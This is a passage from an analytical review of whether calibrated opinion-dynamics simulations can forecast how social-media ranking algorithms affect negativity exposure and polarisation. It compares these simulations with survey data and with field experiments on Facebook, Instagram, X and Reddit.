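Each simulated step represents a day. Users publish posts, scroll through their feeds and retweet some of what they read. They are more likely to stop at a negative post than at any other. The researchers used a language model to classify 190,000 tweets by 500 people as negative or not, then used the results to set the strength of this bias and the share of negative posts that each user writes.

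The first ranker simply shows the newest posts first. The other three use XGBoost, a standard machine-learning method based on decision trees, to predict which posts a user will retweet, and put those at the top. They differ only in the information they receive:

- The negativity ranker receives whether the post is negative and what share of the user's past retweets were negative.
- The popularity ranker receives how often people have retweeted the post, how many retweets the author usually gets, and how often this user has retweeted this author.
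- The combined ranker receives all of this.

These are stand-ins for a real ranker, as in most earlier simulations, but they do learn from the simulated users' behaviour. Unlike X's ranker, they select posts only from accounts the user follows. They also predict only retweets, so they can't test a change in the weight given to replies.

Another limit is that the simulation sets in advance how many retweets each user will make each day, and the user reads until they reach that number or run out of posts. A ranker can therefore change what a user retweets but can hardly make them retweet more, although that is what a platform wants from an engagement-maximising ranker.

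### One month on the real network

The first set of runs simulated one month, starting from the real network of retweets and quotes. Under chronological order, users saw about as much negative content as the accounts they followed had produced. All three engagement-maximising rankers showed them more negative content. The negativity ranker showed the most, on average 26 per cent more than chronological order.

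The abstracts of both versions also mention overexposure of up to 300 per cent for some users. This maximum is less informative than the average, because extreme cases were about as common without an engagement-maximising ranker. The share of users who saw more than 3.5 times as much negative content as their contacts produced was 3.1 per cent under chronological order, 2.6 per cent under each of the negativity and popularity rankers, and 3.6 per cent under the combined one. Chance could explain many of these cases, since the ratio can easily become large when a user's contacts post little negative content.

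Chavalarias and colleagues divided the simulated retweet network into communities and measured how much opinions varied within and between them. The popularity and combined rankers made opinions more similar within communities and further apart between them. The negativity ranker gave the same result as chronological order, although it was also built to maximise engagement. On the real network, then, maximising engagement did not always fragment opinion.

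It is also unclear whether popularity caused the fragmentation. By far the most informative input was how often the user had already retweeted the author, which measures personal history, not popularity. *Faithful playground for online social dynamics studies* (Bouchaud, 2022), the master's thesis where the model originated, had linked fragmentation particularly to rankers that use past interactions between users. Chavalarias and colleagues didn't run a ranker with only the two true popularity inputs. Such a ranker might even reduce fragmentation, as giving popularity a large weight did in Davidson and Ye's simulations. The preprint suggests that regulators might ban certain inputs, but a ban on popularity counts could leave the actual cause in place.

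Fragmentation in this sense can increase without anyone changing their mind. Suppose four users have opinions of 0, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.6. If the users at 0 and 0.5 retweet each other, and so do those at 0.1 and 0.6, each community contains very different opinions but the two averages are close, at 0.25 and 0.35. If the ranker instead leads users to retweet whoever has the closest opinion, the communities become {0, 0.1} and {0.5, 0.6}, with averages of 0.05 and 0.55. Fragmentation is now much higher by the researchers' measures, though no opinion has changed. The published results don't separate this sorting from changes of opinion, and only changes of opinion would count as opinion polarisation.

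The rankers made no difference to the network's modularity, which measures how much more densely people connect within communities than chance would predict. Chavalarias and colleagues explain that years of Twitter's own recommendations had already shaped the starting network, which left little room for change.

### Two months on an artificial network

To see what the rankers would do without that history, the researchers generated a network of 25,000 users in which newcomers tend to follow already well-connected accounts. They drew the users' characteristics from the Twitter data and repeated each simulation ten times. After two simulated months, modularity, fragmentation and exposure to negative content were all higher under the engagement-maximising rankers than under chronological order.

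Negative users also gained influence. Among the 1 per cent of users who received the most retweets per post, those who posted only negative content were more than twice as common as in the whole population. Users who never posted anything negative were absent from this top group under all three engagement-maximising rankers. Chronological order also favoured negative users, because readers were more likely to stop at their posts. Ranking for engagement therefore strengthened an advantage that already existed because of how the simulated users behaved.

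When the researchers varied the users' bias towards negative posts, overexposure appeared as soon as there was any bias, and its size hardly depended on how strong the bias was. An error in the estimated bias would therefore matter little. But the result comes from a model in which users prefer negative posts and the ranker learns their preferences, so it can't establish that real platforms "necessarily" behave the same way.

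The artificial network also depends more on an unfollowing rule that the researchers had to set by hand. Each user has a disagreement score for every account they follow. Each day, the model adds the distance between the user's opinion and that of each post they read from the account, then multiplies the total by 0.9 so that old disagreements fade. When the score exceeds 0.5, the user unfollows the account and follows a randomly chosen contact of a contact.

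These values make users very intolerant. If someone reads one post a day from an account 0.2 away, the score rises to 0.18, 0.34, 0.49 and then 0.62 over four days, by which point they have unfollowed it. At that rate, only accounts within about 0.056 are never unfollowed. Chavalarias and colleagues report that other values gave the same qualitative results. They also applied the rule under every ranker, including chronological order, which avoids attributing all its effects to the recommender, a problem in the comparison by Cinus and colleagues. Even so, such a strict rule could change the apparent size of the difference between two rankers.

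A regulator would learn more from the runs on the real network, because a new ranker is released to users who already have years of contacts. Effects in the month-long simulation on that network were smaller and less consistent.

### How much the fit proves

After 30 daily steps, more than 75 per cent of the fitted opinions were within 0.05 of the opinions measured at the end of October, on a scale where the largest possible distance is 1. The main text of the preprint does not compare this result with a forecast that no opinions would change. If three quarters of users' opinions changed by less than 0.05 that month, that forecast would have done equally well.

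The results for users who moved further are better evidence. For changes larger than 0.05, more than 60 per cent of predictions had a relative error below 25 per cent. If that error is relative to the size of the move, a no-change forecast always has an error of 100 per cent, so the fitted model easily beats it among these users. But this comparison includes only users already known to have moved, and a forecaster doesn't know in advance who they will be. A model that also predicted large moves for users who stayed put could still do worse than the no-change forecast overall.

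The free parameters also improved the fit. For example, if a user at 0.30 retweets only one account, at 0.50, and ends the month at 0.34, a λ of 0.2 fits perfectly. If the user ends at 0.26 instead, a λ of −0.2 fits just as well. Most users retweet many accounts, so a perfect fit is usually impossible, but a separate λ for each user can still absorb changes that have nothing to do with Twitter, such as the effects of an election campaign.

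Another difficulty is that the measured and predicted opinions both depend on retweets. Suppose a user who used to retweet Mélenchon's supporters starts to retweet Macron's. The new retweets move the user towards Macron's camp on the map, and the model, which receives the same retweets, also moves the user that way. The two would agree on the direction even if the user's opinions had not changed. The agreement isn't wholly automatic, because the map also depends on everyone else's retweets and the model must also predict the right size of move. But part of the fit comes from using the same data twice, and finding out how much would require an independent measure, such as a survey of the same users.

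Chavalarias and colleagues also forecast opinions for November, the month after the fit, and report similar accuracy for that month, for other periods and for other map settings. The November forecast is a real validation, but the measured opinions still came from retweets. The researchers don't state in the main text whether the model received the actual November retweets. In a pre-release test, it couldn't receive such data, because nobody would yet have retweeted anything under the new ranker.

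The researchers respond to doubts about accuracy by saying that they aimed only to simulate behaviour faithfully enough to compare rankers, not to predict individual opinions. (Achitouv and Chavalarias (2026), in *D-MODD*, later modelled how individual users' opinions on a climate question change.) The researchers also say that an error of 0.05 doesn't alter the simulation, since opinions only determine the chance of a retweet. This understates the effect of such errors, because with the exponential curve above, an error of 0.05 in the distance between two users raises the chance of a retweet by 28 per cent or lowers it by 22 per cent. The errors may largely cancel across thousands of users, but the researchers need to show this. And if individual accuracy isn't the aim, the 75 per cent figure can't be the main evidence that the simulation is faithful.

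The table separates the results that Chavalarias and colleagues compared with observations from those that exist only in the simulation.

| Result | Observation it was compared with | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Opinions after one month | Positions on the retweet map | Over 75% within 0.05; similar accuracy in November |
| How often one user retweets another | Retweets on Twitter | The combined ranker matched pairs with more than 10 a month; no ranker matched the less active pairs |
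| Opinion differences between communities | Communities on Twitter | Close to the observed value under the popularity and combined rankers |
| Opinion variety within communities | Communities on Twitter | Too high under every ranker |
| Extra negative content in feeds | None | Simulated only |
| Influence of negative users | None | Simulated only |
| Effect of replacing one ranker with another | None | Simulated only |

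The comparison of retweet counts is the most relevant to a test of rankers. Among the more active pairs, the popularity ranker produced too many frequent retweets and chronological order too few, while the combined ranker, the most complete one, was about right. The choice of ranker therefore visibly affected the simulated data. However, the simulation started from a network built from retweets and quotes of the same period, so some resemblance to the real data was guaranteed.

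### No observed change of ranker

Outside evidence supports the direction of the finding about negative content. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (2023), by the same three researchers, used a browser extension to compare people's timelines with the accounts they followed. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2024) cite this audit and another study as evidence that Twitter's ranker amplified toxic and divisive content, and note that studies of Facebook had not found a similar distortion. Toxic content isn't quite the same as negative content, and an audit of timelines can't show whether anyone's opinion changed.

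The decisive test for opinions would be to fit the model to data from before a known change of ranker and forecast what happens afterwards. Chavalarias and colleagues did not attempt this. A suitable experiment, reported in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), randomly assigned active American users to a chronological or an algorithmic feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching to the algorithmic feed increased engagement and moved political opinions in a conservative direction. The French simulation would have been unlikely to predict either effect, because it fixes the number of retweets in advance and its measures of fragmentation don't change if everyone moves the same distance in the same direction.

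## Do calibrated models predict how opinions change?

Chavalarias and colleagues' study of French Twitter left open whether a fitted simulation forecasts opinions any better than assuming that nothing will change. Moor-Smith and Carpentras (2026), in *Testing the validity of multiple opinion dynamics models*, tested four models against that assumption using European survey data. None consistently beat it, and calibration mostly switched off the influence between agents. Other researchers report far better results, but most tested whether a model can match opinions already measured, which is easier than predicting how opinions will change.

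### A score with "no change" as its zero

Two of the four models are the standard ones, Deffuant and Hegselmann-Krause. The other two are meant to be more realistic. One comes from an experiment on opinion change, and the other, by Duggins, gives each agent its own levels of intolerance, susceptibility and conformity.

Each model takes the distribution of answers in one survey wave and forecasts the distribution in the next. Moor-Smith and Carpentras measure the error with the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average amount by which people would have to shift their answers to turn the forecast into the observed result. They add up the errors over all waves and compare the total with that of a no-change forecast, which repeats the previous wave:

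score = 1 − (model's error / no-change error)

They call this score explained variance, although it compares distances, not variances. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that does as well as the no-change forecast scores 0. If the model's errors add up to 0.44 and the no-change forecast's to 0.40, the score is 1 − 0.44/0.40 = −0.10. The model therefore did worse than the no-change forecast, which an analyst could not tell from the 0.44 alone.

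### Tests on simulated populations

Moor-Smith and Carpentras first tested the method on data they had simulated themselves. They used each model to generate 100 histories of 1,000 agents over ten waves, fitted the parameters to the first five waves and kept the last five for validation. When opinions changed a lot between waves, the fitted models forecast about as well as the models that had produced the data.

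The Duggins model was the exception, because even the original version with its original parameters scored below zero in 72 per cent of runs. It draws new traits for every agent in each run, so two runs from the same start can differ widely. Moor-Smith and Carpentras acknowledge that their score favours models that give similar results every time, so a low score for a very random model doesn't show that the model is wrong.

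Even a correct model can predict worse than a no-change forecast when opinions change little. Suppose only one pair of agents meets between two waves. The no-change forecast is wrong about those two agents. The correct model picks a pair at random, probably a different one, and is then wrong about four. In such cases the fitting procedure often settled on values that stopped all interaction, such as a confidence bound or a number of meetings close to zero, so the forecast became a copy of the previous wave. Moor-Smith and Carpentras call this "freezing", and also saw it when they added random noise to the simulated opinions. The more noise they added, the closer the scores came to zero.

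### Six questions from the European Social Survey

The European Social Survey questions a new sample of people in each country roughly every two years. Moor-Smith and Carpentras used eleven countries with comparable data for all eleven waves from 2002 to 2024, and converted the answers to a 0 to 1 scale. Many answers hardly changed, so they considered only questions for which the distances between successive waves added up to at least 0.3. From these they chose six:

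- trust in other people, in Hungary
- happiness, in Portugal
- religiosity, in Portugal
- attitudes to immigration, in the United Kingdom
- trust in the United Nations, in Slovenia
- satisfaction with democracy, in Finland

On all six the scores clustered around zero, and the fitted parameters showed that the models had tended to freeze.

A frozen model is useless for comparing rankers, because agents who don't influence each other keep the same opinions whichever posts they see.

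### How far the failure reaches

Moor-Smith and Carpentras write that real opinion change appears "completely incompatible" with the tested models. This claim is too strong, though they also warn against extending the result to all models of opinion change.

The Deffuant model fails partly because its meetings never change the population's average opinion. Suppose three people have opinions of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and good economic news raises each by 0.05 before the next wave. The no-change forecast is off by 0.05. If the first two people meet in the model and settle on 0.35, the error rises to 0.117 and the score is −1.33. Other values of ε and μ can't reduce the error below 0.05, because the Wasserstein distance is never smaller than the difference between the predicted and actual averages. The model's best possible score here is therefore zero, which it gets by leaving every opinion unchanged.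 The Hegselmann-Krause model can shift the average, but only as a side effect of how opinions are spread, so it can't represent the news either.

Outside events may explain much of the rest. Moor-Smith and Carpentras argue that a total change of 0.3 is large enough for their method to recover the right model. In their noise-free simulated data, however, all of the change came from agents influencing one another. In a real country, such influence may cause only a small part of the change, and their noise tests suggest that even a correct model would then freeze. They accept that noise could be hiding the signal.

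Sampling adds to the noise, since each wave questions different people. If 1,500 people answer and opinions are evenly spread, two waves will differ by about 0.01 even if nobody has changed their mind. A total of 0.3 over ten intervals is only 0.03 per interval. The noise tests don't quite cover this problem, because in those tests the noisy opinions became the starting point for the next wave, as if people really had changed. A further difficulty is the lack of opinion measures that correspond directly to a model's variables, which *Propagation of measurement error in opinion dynamics models* describes as a major obstacle to testing.

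The surveys also cover whole countries, including people who never use the platform, and don't record what anyone's feed showed. A platform with an exposure log would have much better data. Panel surveys, which follow the same people over time, would remove the sampling problem, but Starnini and colleagues note that they usually lack information about who is in contact with whom.

The score is also based only on the population's distribution of opinions. Starnini and colleagues describe a study of the same survey in which distributions varied less from year to year than between countries or topics. In separate panel surveys, individuals often change their answers, so many of those changes evidently cancel out. The no-change forecast is therefore harder to beat for a population than for its members, and a model that fails to beat it for the population might still predict individuals' opinions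 reasonably well.

A model can forecast overall drift poorly and still correctly estimate the difference between two rankers. Suppose that a year after launch the two political camps would be 0.40 apart under the old ranker and 0.45 under the new one. A simulation that leaves out an election campaign forecasts 0.30 and 0.35. Both forecasts are 0.10 too low, but the simulation still gets the 0.05 difference between the rankers right.

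Such luck is less likely in a strict bounded-confidence model. With ε at 0.35, camps influence each other when they are 0.30 apart but not when they are 0.40 apart. The simulation could then predict that showing people more of the other side brings the camps together, when the campaign has already pushed them too far apart to influence each other. Accurate forecasts of drift would have been a good reason to trust the comparison between rankers. Without them, the case for trusting it depends more on experiments in which a platform changes its ranking.

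### Matching opinions that are already known

Gestefeld and Lorenz (2023), in *Calibrating an Opinion Dynamics Model to Empirical Opinion Distributions and Transitions*, got a much better fit from the same survey. Their model replaces the strict confidence bound with a more general one and also lets agents change their opinions independently of other agents. They calibrated it to 1,235 distributions of trust in institutions, from different countries and years, and it reproduced most of them closely. It also matched yearly changes in individual Swiss people's trust in their government fairly well. The generalised bound was crucial to this accuracy, which is some of the better evidence that people discount opinions far from their own.

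But Gestefeld and Lorenz fitted the model to the data it was supposed to reproduce. An analyst who has seen a country's 2016 answers can choose parameters that generate them. Forecasting the 2018 answers means keeping those parameters fixed, and the four models failed at this. Gestefeld and Lorenz's model also contains no ranker. It was poor at reproducing people with extreme or neutral attitudes, and a test for polarisation has to get the extremes right.

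In *The drivers of online polarization*, Valensise, Cinelli and Quattrociocchi (2022) fitted models to data on vaccines from Facebook, abortion from Twitter, and politics and news from Reddit and Gab. In their own model, each of 5,000 agents averages the opinions of contacts whose views fall within a window. One parameter sets the window's width, and another shifts the window towards the nearer end of the opinion scale. For example, an agent at 0.6 with a radius of 0.2 and a shift of 0.1 averages opinions from 0.5 to 0.9. A third parameter strengthens links to contacts inside the window and weakens links to the others.

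They ran 900 combinations of these three parameters and two more that describe the starting opinions. For each platform they kept the combination that best matched the users' opinions together with the average opinions of their contacts. They did the same with two rival models. Each of the three models could match several of the platforms, but none matched all four. Many different settings fitted almost equally well. On Reddit and Gab the starting opinions mattered most, so much of the fit there came from what the researchers had put in.

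Valensise and colleagues had one distribution per platform and used it to choose the settings, so they held out no data for testing. Their model can in principle represent a new ranker, because they attribute the window to the platform's algorithm and not to the users' tolerance. However, they inferred the window from opinions and contacts without observing any feed. The narrow window that fitted Twitter best could reflect the ranker, intolerant users, or the topic, which was abortion. An engineer cannot tell from the fit how changing the weight of a reply would alter the window.

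A good match to two separated camps is particularly weak evidence for any one model, because so many processes produce that pattern. The review by Starnini and colleagues covers models in which:

- people move away from opponents
- people pick up arguments from others on their own side
- people give more weight to evidence that agrees with them
- people average everything they hear but drop contacts who disagree
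- an algorithm filters what people see

A population can also stay divided because people are attached to their initial opinions, or because it started out split and nobody changed their mind. An analyst could probably fit several of these models to the same two-peaked chart, but their predictions would differ about what happens when a ranker shows more posts from the other side. According to Starnini and colleagues, survey answers on political topics often have five peaks rather than two, with one in the centre, one at each extreme and one in between on each side.

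The word "predict" can also mislead. Vendeville (2025), in *Voter model can accurately predict individual opinions in online populations*, inferred which party French Twitter users supported in the 2017 presidential campaign, and was right for 92.5 per cent of them. In the voter model, people copy the opinion of a randomly chosen contact, with no confidence bound. Vendeville fixed the opinions of the official accounts of parties and similar political bodies, then used the retweet network to calculate which party each user would support most often in the long run.

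This test was fair in one respect, because the calculation did not use the users' own party labels. But it classified people at a single time and did not forecast change. Among the 73 per cent of users who had retweeted a political account directly, picking the party they retweeted most was right for 95.1 per cent, nearly as often as the model, which was right for 96.2 per cent. The calculation could account for a new ranker only by using the retweets that ranker caused, and nobody has that data before release.

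### Following users over time

In *D-MODD*, Achitouv and colleagues did model change. They used 32 million retweets about climate change from 2022 and built a network for each three-week period, moving forward one week at a time. This gave 50 networks with about 692,000 accounts in total. They placed every account on an axis where the centre of a set of known climate activists always lies at +2 and the centre of a set of known deniers at −2. An account's position x then changes according to

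dx = F(x) dt + √(2D(x)) dW

where F(x) is the average pull at that position, D(x) is the strength of random movement there, and dW is a random step. The data showed a pull towards whichever camp was nearer, and more random movement between the camps than inside them. The fitted model closely reproduced the observed chances of moving from one position to another in a week. It did so without any influence between users, so a good description of how opinions move is not evidence that bounded confidence, or any other kind of influence, is moving them.

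The check was also easier than a forecast, because Achitouv and colleagues estimated the pull and the randomness from the same movements in 2022 that the model then reproduced. They could have fitted the model to the first half of the year and forecast the second. Successive three-week periods share two weeks of data, which makes positions look steadier than they are, though Achitouv and colleagues report similar dynamics for periods of one and two weeks.

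Errors in the measured positions could also create some of the pull. If an account's true position is always 2 but random error puts it at 3 one week, it will probably be closer to 2 the next and seem to have returned to its camp. Such errors seem to be large, because half of the 30 accounts that moved most belonged to institutions or professionals, including charities, United Nations bodies and climate scientists. Achitouv and colleagues suggest that both sides share these accounts' factual posts. Retweets by climate deniers could therefore shift a United Nations body's measured position even though its views haven't changed.

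The model can't test a ranker before release, because nobody can estimate the pull and randomness under the new ranker until people have used it. Even after release, the model would miss an important kind of polarisation, in which the two camps move further apart, because the method resets them to +2 and −2 in every period.

*Predicting Opinion Dynamics via Sociologically-Informed Neural Networks* (Okawa and Iwata, 2022) comes closest to a real forecast of individual opinions. Okawa and Iwata trained a neural network on Twitter and Reddit posts labelled by opinion, and penalised it for departing from the equations of an opinion model, such as bounded confidence. The network then predicted users' opinions after the period covered by the training data. On three real and three synthetic datasets, it did better than six existing methods, including classical opinion models alone. This result supports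 combining a neural network with an opinion model more than it supports bounded confidence itself, and it doesn't show that the method beats a forecast of no change.

The method learns from users' posts and profile descriptions, not from what their feeds showed them, which is a problem for testing rankers. One of the equations Okawa and Iwata consider uses a distance formula to set the chance that two users interact. Sîrbu and colleagues used the same formula to represent a ranker, but Okawa and Iwata use it to describe the users. On a real platform, both the ranker and the users affect who interacts with whom, so the formula's fitted exponent would combine their effects, and an analyst about to replace the ranker wouldn't know how much of the exponent to change.

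## Do simulated effects of a ranking change match effects measured in people?

A simulation that misjudges how opinions drift could still correctly predict the difference between two rankers. Testing this means changing the ranking for real people and comparing the result with a forecast. D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026) did this on a small scale in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, and their forecasts were fairly accurate. However, their model covers only which news articles people click on, and its users' opinions never change. Larger experiments on Facebook, Instagram, Reddit and X have measured what people think and feel after a ranking change. No published study appears to have used a bounded-confidence model to forecast the result of a real ranking change and then checked the forecast.

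### A simulation tested on live rankings

D'Ignazi and colleagues built a news page for the experiment. Each participant first gave their position on a topic, from −2 (strongly left) to 2 (strongly right). The page then listed ten articles about a single event, two from outlets at each of the five positions. The participant clicked on one article and reported whether they would like or share it on social media. Everyone did this once for each of four topics: gender policies, vaccination, immigration and climate change.

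In the first stage, 432 Americans saw the articles in random order, so the researchers could separate the effect of an article's place in the list from the effect of its content. Moving up one place made an article 9 per cent more likely to be clicked, so the top article was a little over twice as likely to be clicked as the bottom one. People at every position preferred articles that shared their views. Those at the two extremes said they would like or share about half of the articles they clicked on, compared with 30 to 40 per cent for everyone else.

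The researchers then gave these habits to simulated users, who arrived one after another and changed the ranking for whoever came next. A click earned an article one point, and a like or share earned it η more points. Left, centre and right users each had their own ranking. At λ = 0, everyone's clicks counted equally in all three, so the rankings were identical. At λ = 1, each group's ranking depended only on that group's clicks.

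The value of η matters because people with extreme views like and share more. At η = 100, a click by someone who likes or shares half of what they read is worth 1 + 0.5 × 100 = 51 points on average, and a click by someone who likes or shares 35 per cent is worth 36. At η = 0, both clicks are worth one point. The researchers ran 1,000 simulations per setting, each with 250 users. Audience polarisation, the gap between what the two sides clicked on, rose steadily with both η and personalisation (λ), and λ had the larger effect.

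Finally, 1,534 new participants used live rankings that changed with their clicks. The researchers compared a neutral ranker, with η and λ both at 0, with an engagement ranker, with η at 100 and λ at 1. They ran each ranker three separate times per topic, for a total of 24 runs with about 253 participants each. Under the engagement ranker, left- and right-leaning participants clicked on extreme articles from their own side about 20 per cent more, and most of these extra clicks replaced clicks on centrist articles. Extreme-right articles had an average rank of 7.7 out of 10 in the neutral lists and 3.2 in the engagement ranker's lists for right-leaning users.

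Audience polarisation rose in three of the four topics. The exception was gender policies, one of the two topics where the ranker had the strongest effects in the simulations. The correlation between simulated and measured audience polarisation was 0.88 across the eight combinations of topic and ranker.

### What the correlation measures

A correlation across those eight combinations reflects both how much the topics differ from one another and how much the ranker changes each topic. A regulator needs only the ranker's effect. The invented figures below show how much the two can differ.

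| Invented topic | Measured, old ranker | Measured, new ranker | Simulated, old ranker | Simulated, new ranker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| D | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.0 |

This simulation predicts the wrong direction for the new ranker's effect in every topic. Its correlation with the measurements is still 0.76, which is statistically significant for eight pairs, because it orders the topics correctly. A simulation in which the ranker made no difference could reach a correlation of 0.94 with the same measurements.

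D'Ignazi and colleagues did much better than that. They also measured how extreme the clicked articles were, and their simulations forecast a rise in both measures for all four topics. Seven of those eight rises occurred, although one of the seven was too small to be statistically significant. Comparing the forecast change with the measured change in each topic would be more useful for testing rankers, but four topics provide only four such pairs.

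There were also only three runs for each ranker in each topic. All the participants in a run share one ranking history, in which an early click can lift an article for everyone who follows, so their clicks are not independent and the natural unit of analysis is the run. Even if all three runs under the engagement ranker came out above all three under the neutral one, chance would produce that result one time in twenty. The researchers acknowledge that three runs are too few for a significance test. They instead tested individual clicks and then blocks of 10 to 50 clicks, which gave the same pattern. Pooling the runs from all four topics would have allowed a proper test at the level of runs.

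The two rankers were also about as different as the model allows. Real updates, such as X's changes to the weight of a reply, are usually smaller. A simulation that can distinguish two opposite rankers may still fail to distinguish two similar ones. Because the researchers changed η and λ together, the finding that personalisation matters more comes only from the simulations.

The most important limit for opinion polarisation is that each participant saw each topic only once. The ranking learned from people, but nobody returned to a feed that had adapted to them, so the experiment could not have detected a change of opinion. The model also does not allow opinions to change and has no confidence bound. The study therefore supports the procedure of measuring behaviour under random exposure, simulating the rankers and testing the forecast on new people, but it provides no direct evidence about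 bounded confidence.

Researchers could follow the same procedure with a bounded-confidence model if they asked for each person's opinion again after reading and brought the same people back for several weeks. They would need a separate opinion for each topic, because many participants who called themselves moderate overall took a strong position on a particular topic. An agent with a single political opinion would represent these participants inaccurately.

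### Experiments on Facebook and Instagram in 2020

Around the 2020 US presidential election, academics and Meta changed volunteers' Facebook and Instagram feeds and surveyed their attitudes. Three of these experiments are directly relevant to ranking.

In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one for three months. The study included more than 20,000 Facebook users and a similar number of Instagram users, according to the journalist Mathew Ingram. People spent much less time on both platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content. On Facebook, they also saw less uncivil content and more content from moderate friends. Neither issue polarisation nor affective polarisation changed significantly.

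*Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023) reports an experiment that removed all reshared posts from Facebook feeds for three months. Users saw much less political news, clicked on partisan news less often and knew less about current events. Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) quotes the academic co-chairs as saying that the change "did not significantly affect political polarization".

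The third experiment is the closest to what bounded-confidence simulations are used to study. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) lowered the ranking of all posts from friends, pages and groups that shared the user's political leaning. Among 23,377 users, like-minded sources supplied 53.7 per cent of the posts seen in the control group and 36.2 per cent in the treated group. Most of the freed space went to sources with no clear leaning, whose share rose from 25.6 to 35.9 per cent, while the share from opposing sources rose from 20.7 to 27.9 per cent.

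After users had seen fewer like-minded posts for up to three months, none of eight attitude measures had changed detectably, including ideological extremity, positions on issues and affective polarisation. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on each. Users also partly offset the change, because they became more likely to engage with the like-minded posts they saw and less likely to engage with opposing ones. A simulation with fixed click habits would miss this response.

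### Experiments on X and across platforms

In an experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues, users assigned to switch from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction on an index of views on policy and current affairs (95 per cent interval 0.04 to 0.21). Switching from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one made no detectable difference. Affective polarisation did not change in either group.

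Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. Users who tried the algorithmic feed began to follow conservative activists, and people who turn the algorithm off still follow the accounts it led them to. In the chronological feeds of users who had tried the algorithm, posts from conservative accounts were 60 per cent more common than in the feeds of people who had never switched. However, the two groups had chosen different feeds before the experiment and may differ in other ways. The shift seems to have occurred mainly among Republicans and independents, although the sample was too small to be sure. If Democrats did not shift, the two sides' policy opinions moved apart while their feelings about each other did not change.

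In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues instead changed the tone of the feed. Their experiment appeared in *Science* in 2025. A browser extension sent each participant's X feed to a language model, which scored political posts for eight traits, such as hostility to the other party and support for political violence. The extension then moved posts with at least four of these traits further down the feed or, in a parallel experiment, added more such posts from the user's own side.

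After a week, participants who saw fewer such posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100, and those who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. Both estimates are uncertain, with 95 per cent intervals that almost reach zero. Three quarters of participants said they had noticed no effect of the extension, so few were probably giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

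Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of alternative rankers so far, reported in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. They assigned 9,386 people to a control group or one of five alternative rankers, which worked on Facebook, Reddit and X at once for up to six months around the 2024 US election. Some of the rankers promoted posts likely to appeal to both parties, and another added news from reliable outlets. Together, the five rankers reduced an index of affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. Two of them had statistically significant individual effects, of 0.042 and 0.044 standard deviations.

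Whether an effect of 0.027 standard deviations is large depends on what it is compared with. Stray and colleagues compare the 1.5-degree fall in the gap between people's feelings towards the two parties with the gap's growth in the United States, which has been about 0.6 degrees a year. By that measure, the change reversed about two and a half years of growth. In *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?*, Cunningham estimates that affective polarisation grew by 1.1 standard deviations in 40 years. At that rate, 0.027 is about one year's growth.

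| Experiment | Change to the feed | People and time | Political opinions | Feelings about the other side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Chronological order (Facebook, Instagram) | Over 20,000 on Facebook, similar on Instagram; 3 months | No significant change | No significant change |
| *Reshares on social media amplify political news* | No reshared posts (Facebook) | US volunteers; 3 months | No significant change | No significant change |
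| Nyhan and colleagues | A third less like-minded content (Facebook) | 23,377; 3 months | Any effect below 0.12 s.d. | Any effect below 0.12 s.d. |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Algorithm switched on (X) | 1,206; 7 weeks | 0.12 s.d. more conservative | No significant change |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Algorithm switched off (X) | 3,759; 7 weeks | No significant change | No significant change |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Fewer hostile posts (X) | 727; 1 week | Not a main outcome | 2.1 degrees warmer |
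| Piccardi and colleagues | More hostile posts (X) | 529; 1 week | Not a main outcome | 2.5 degrees colder |
| Stray and colleagues | Five alternative rankers (Facebook, Reddit, X) | 9,386; up to 6 months | Not a main outcome | Polarisation index 0.027 s.d. lower |

Bounded-confidence models can't be tested against the experiments that shifted polarisation, those by Piccardi and by Stray, because the agents in these models have no feelings about one another. A post in the model is only a position, so a ranker that filled a user's feed with insults from their own side would also look harmless.

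### The dispute over the 2020 experiments

Critics of the Facebook and Instagram experiments mostly accept the measurements but question the setting. Reason, an American magazine, reports that the Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen thought autumn 2020 was too late for a fair test of a chronological feed. The findings on X give her objection some support. If years of algorithmic ranking have shaped whom people follow, turning the algorithm off for three months doesn't show how it had affected them before. Nyhan and colleagues say that their design can't capture the effects of earlier Facebook use or effects that build up over years.

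Cunningham, a former data scientist at Facebook and Twitter, adds that Facebook had already sharply reduced partisan content before the experiments began, so the normal feed used for comparison was unusually mild. Cunningham estimates that the experiments reduced the political content a user saw by only about 15 per cent for a month and a half. (The treatments ran for three months, but in the experiment by Nyhan and colleagues the first survey after the election came about halfway through.) Given these limits, Cunningham guesses that the total effect of social media could be 10 or 20 times what such an experiment would measure.

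With that multiplier, social media could account for most of the growth in American polarisation, but the multiplier isn't evidence that it does. Cunningham thinks it probably doesn't, partly because polarisation had been growing for 20 years before social media existed and other countries have not seen a similar rise.

### Effects that spread between users

These experiments, like any live comparison of scattered users, also miss effects that spread between users. Stray and colleagues expect their rankers to have a larger effect if a platform adopts them for everyone, because less polarised users share posts that are less polarising and because journalists and politicians might change what they write.

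A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a new ranker moves a user by an amount d directly, and that each user also moves by a fraction k of the average change among the people they read. In an experiment on a handful of users, the people they read have not changed, so the treated users move by d. After a full launch everyone moves by the same amount, c, which includes the effect of everyone else's change:

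c = d + k · c, so c = d / (1 − k)

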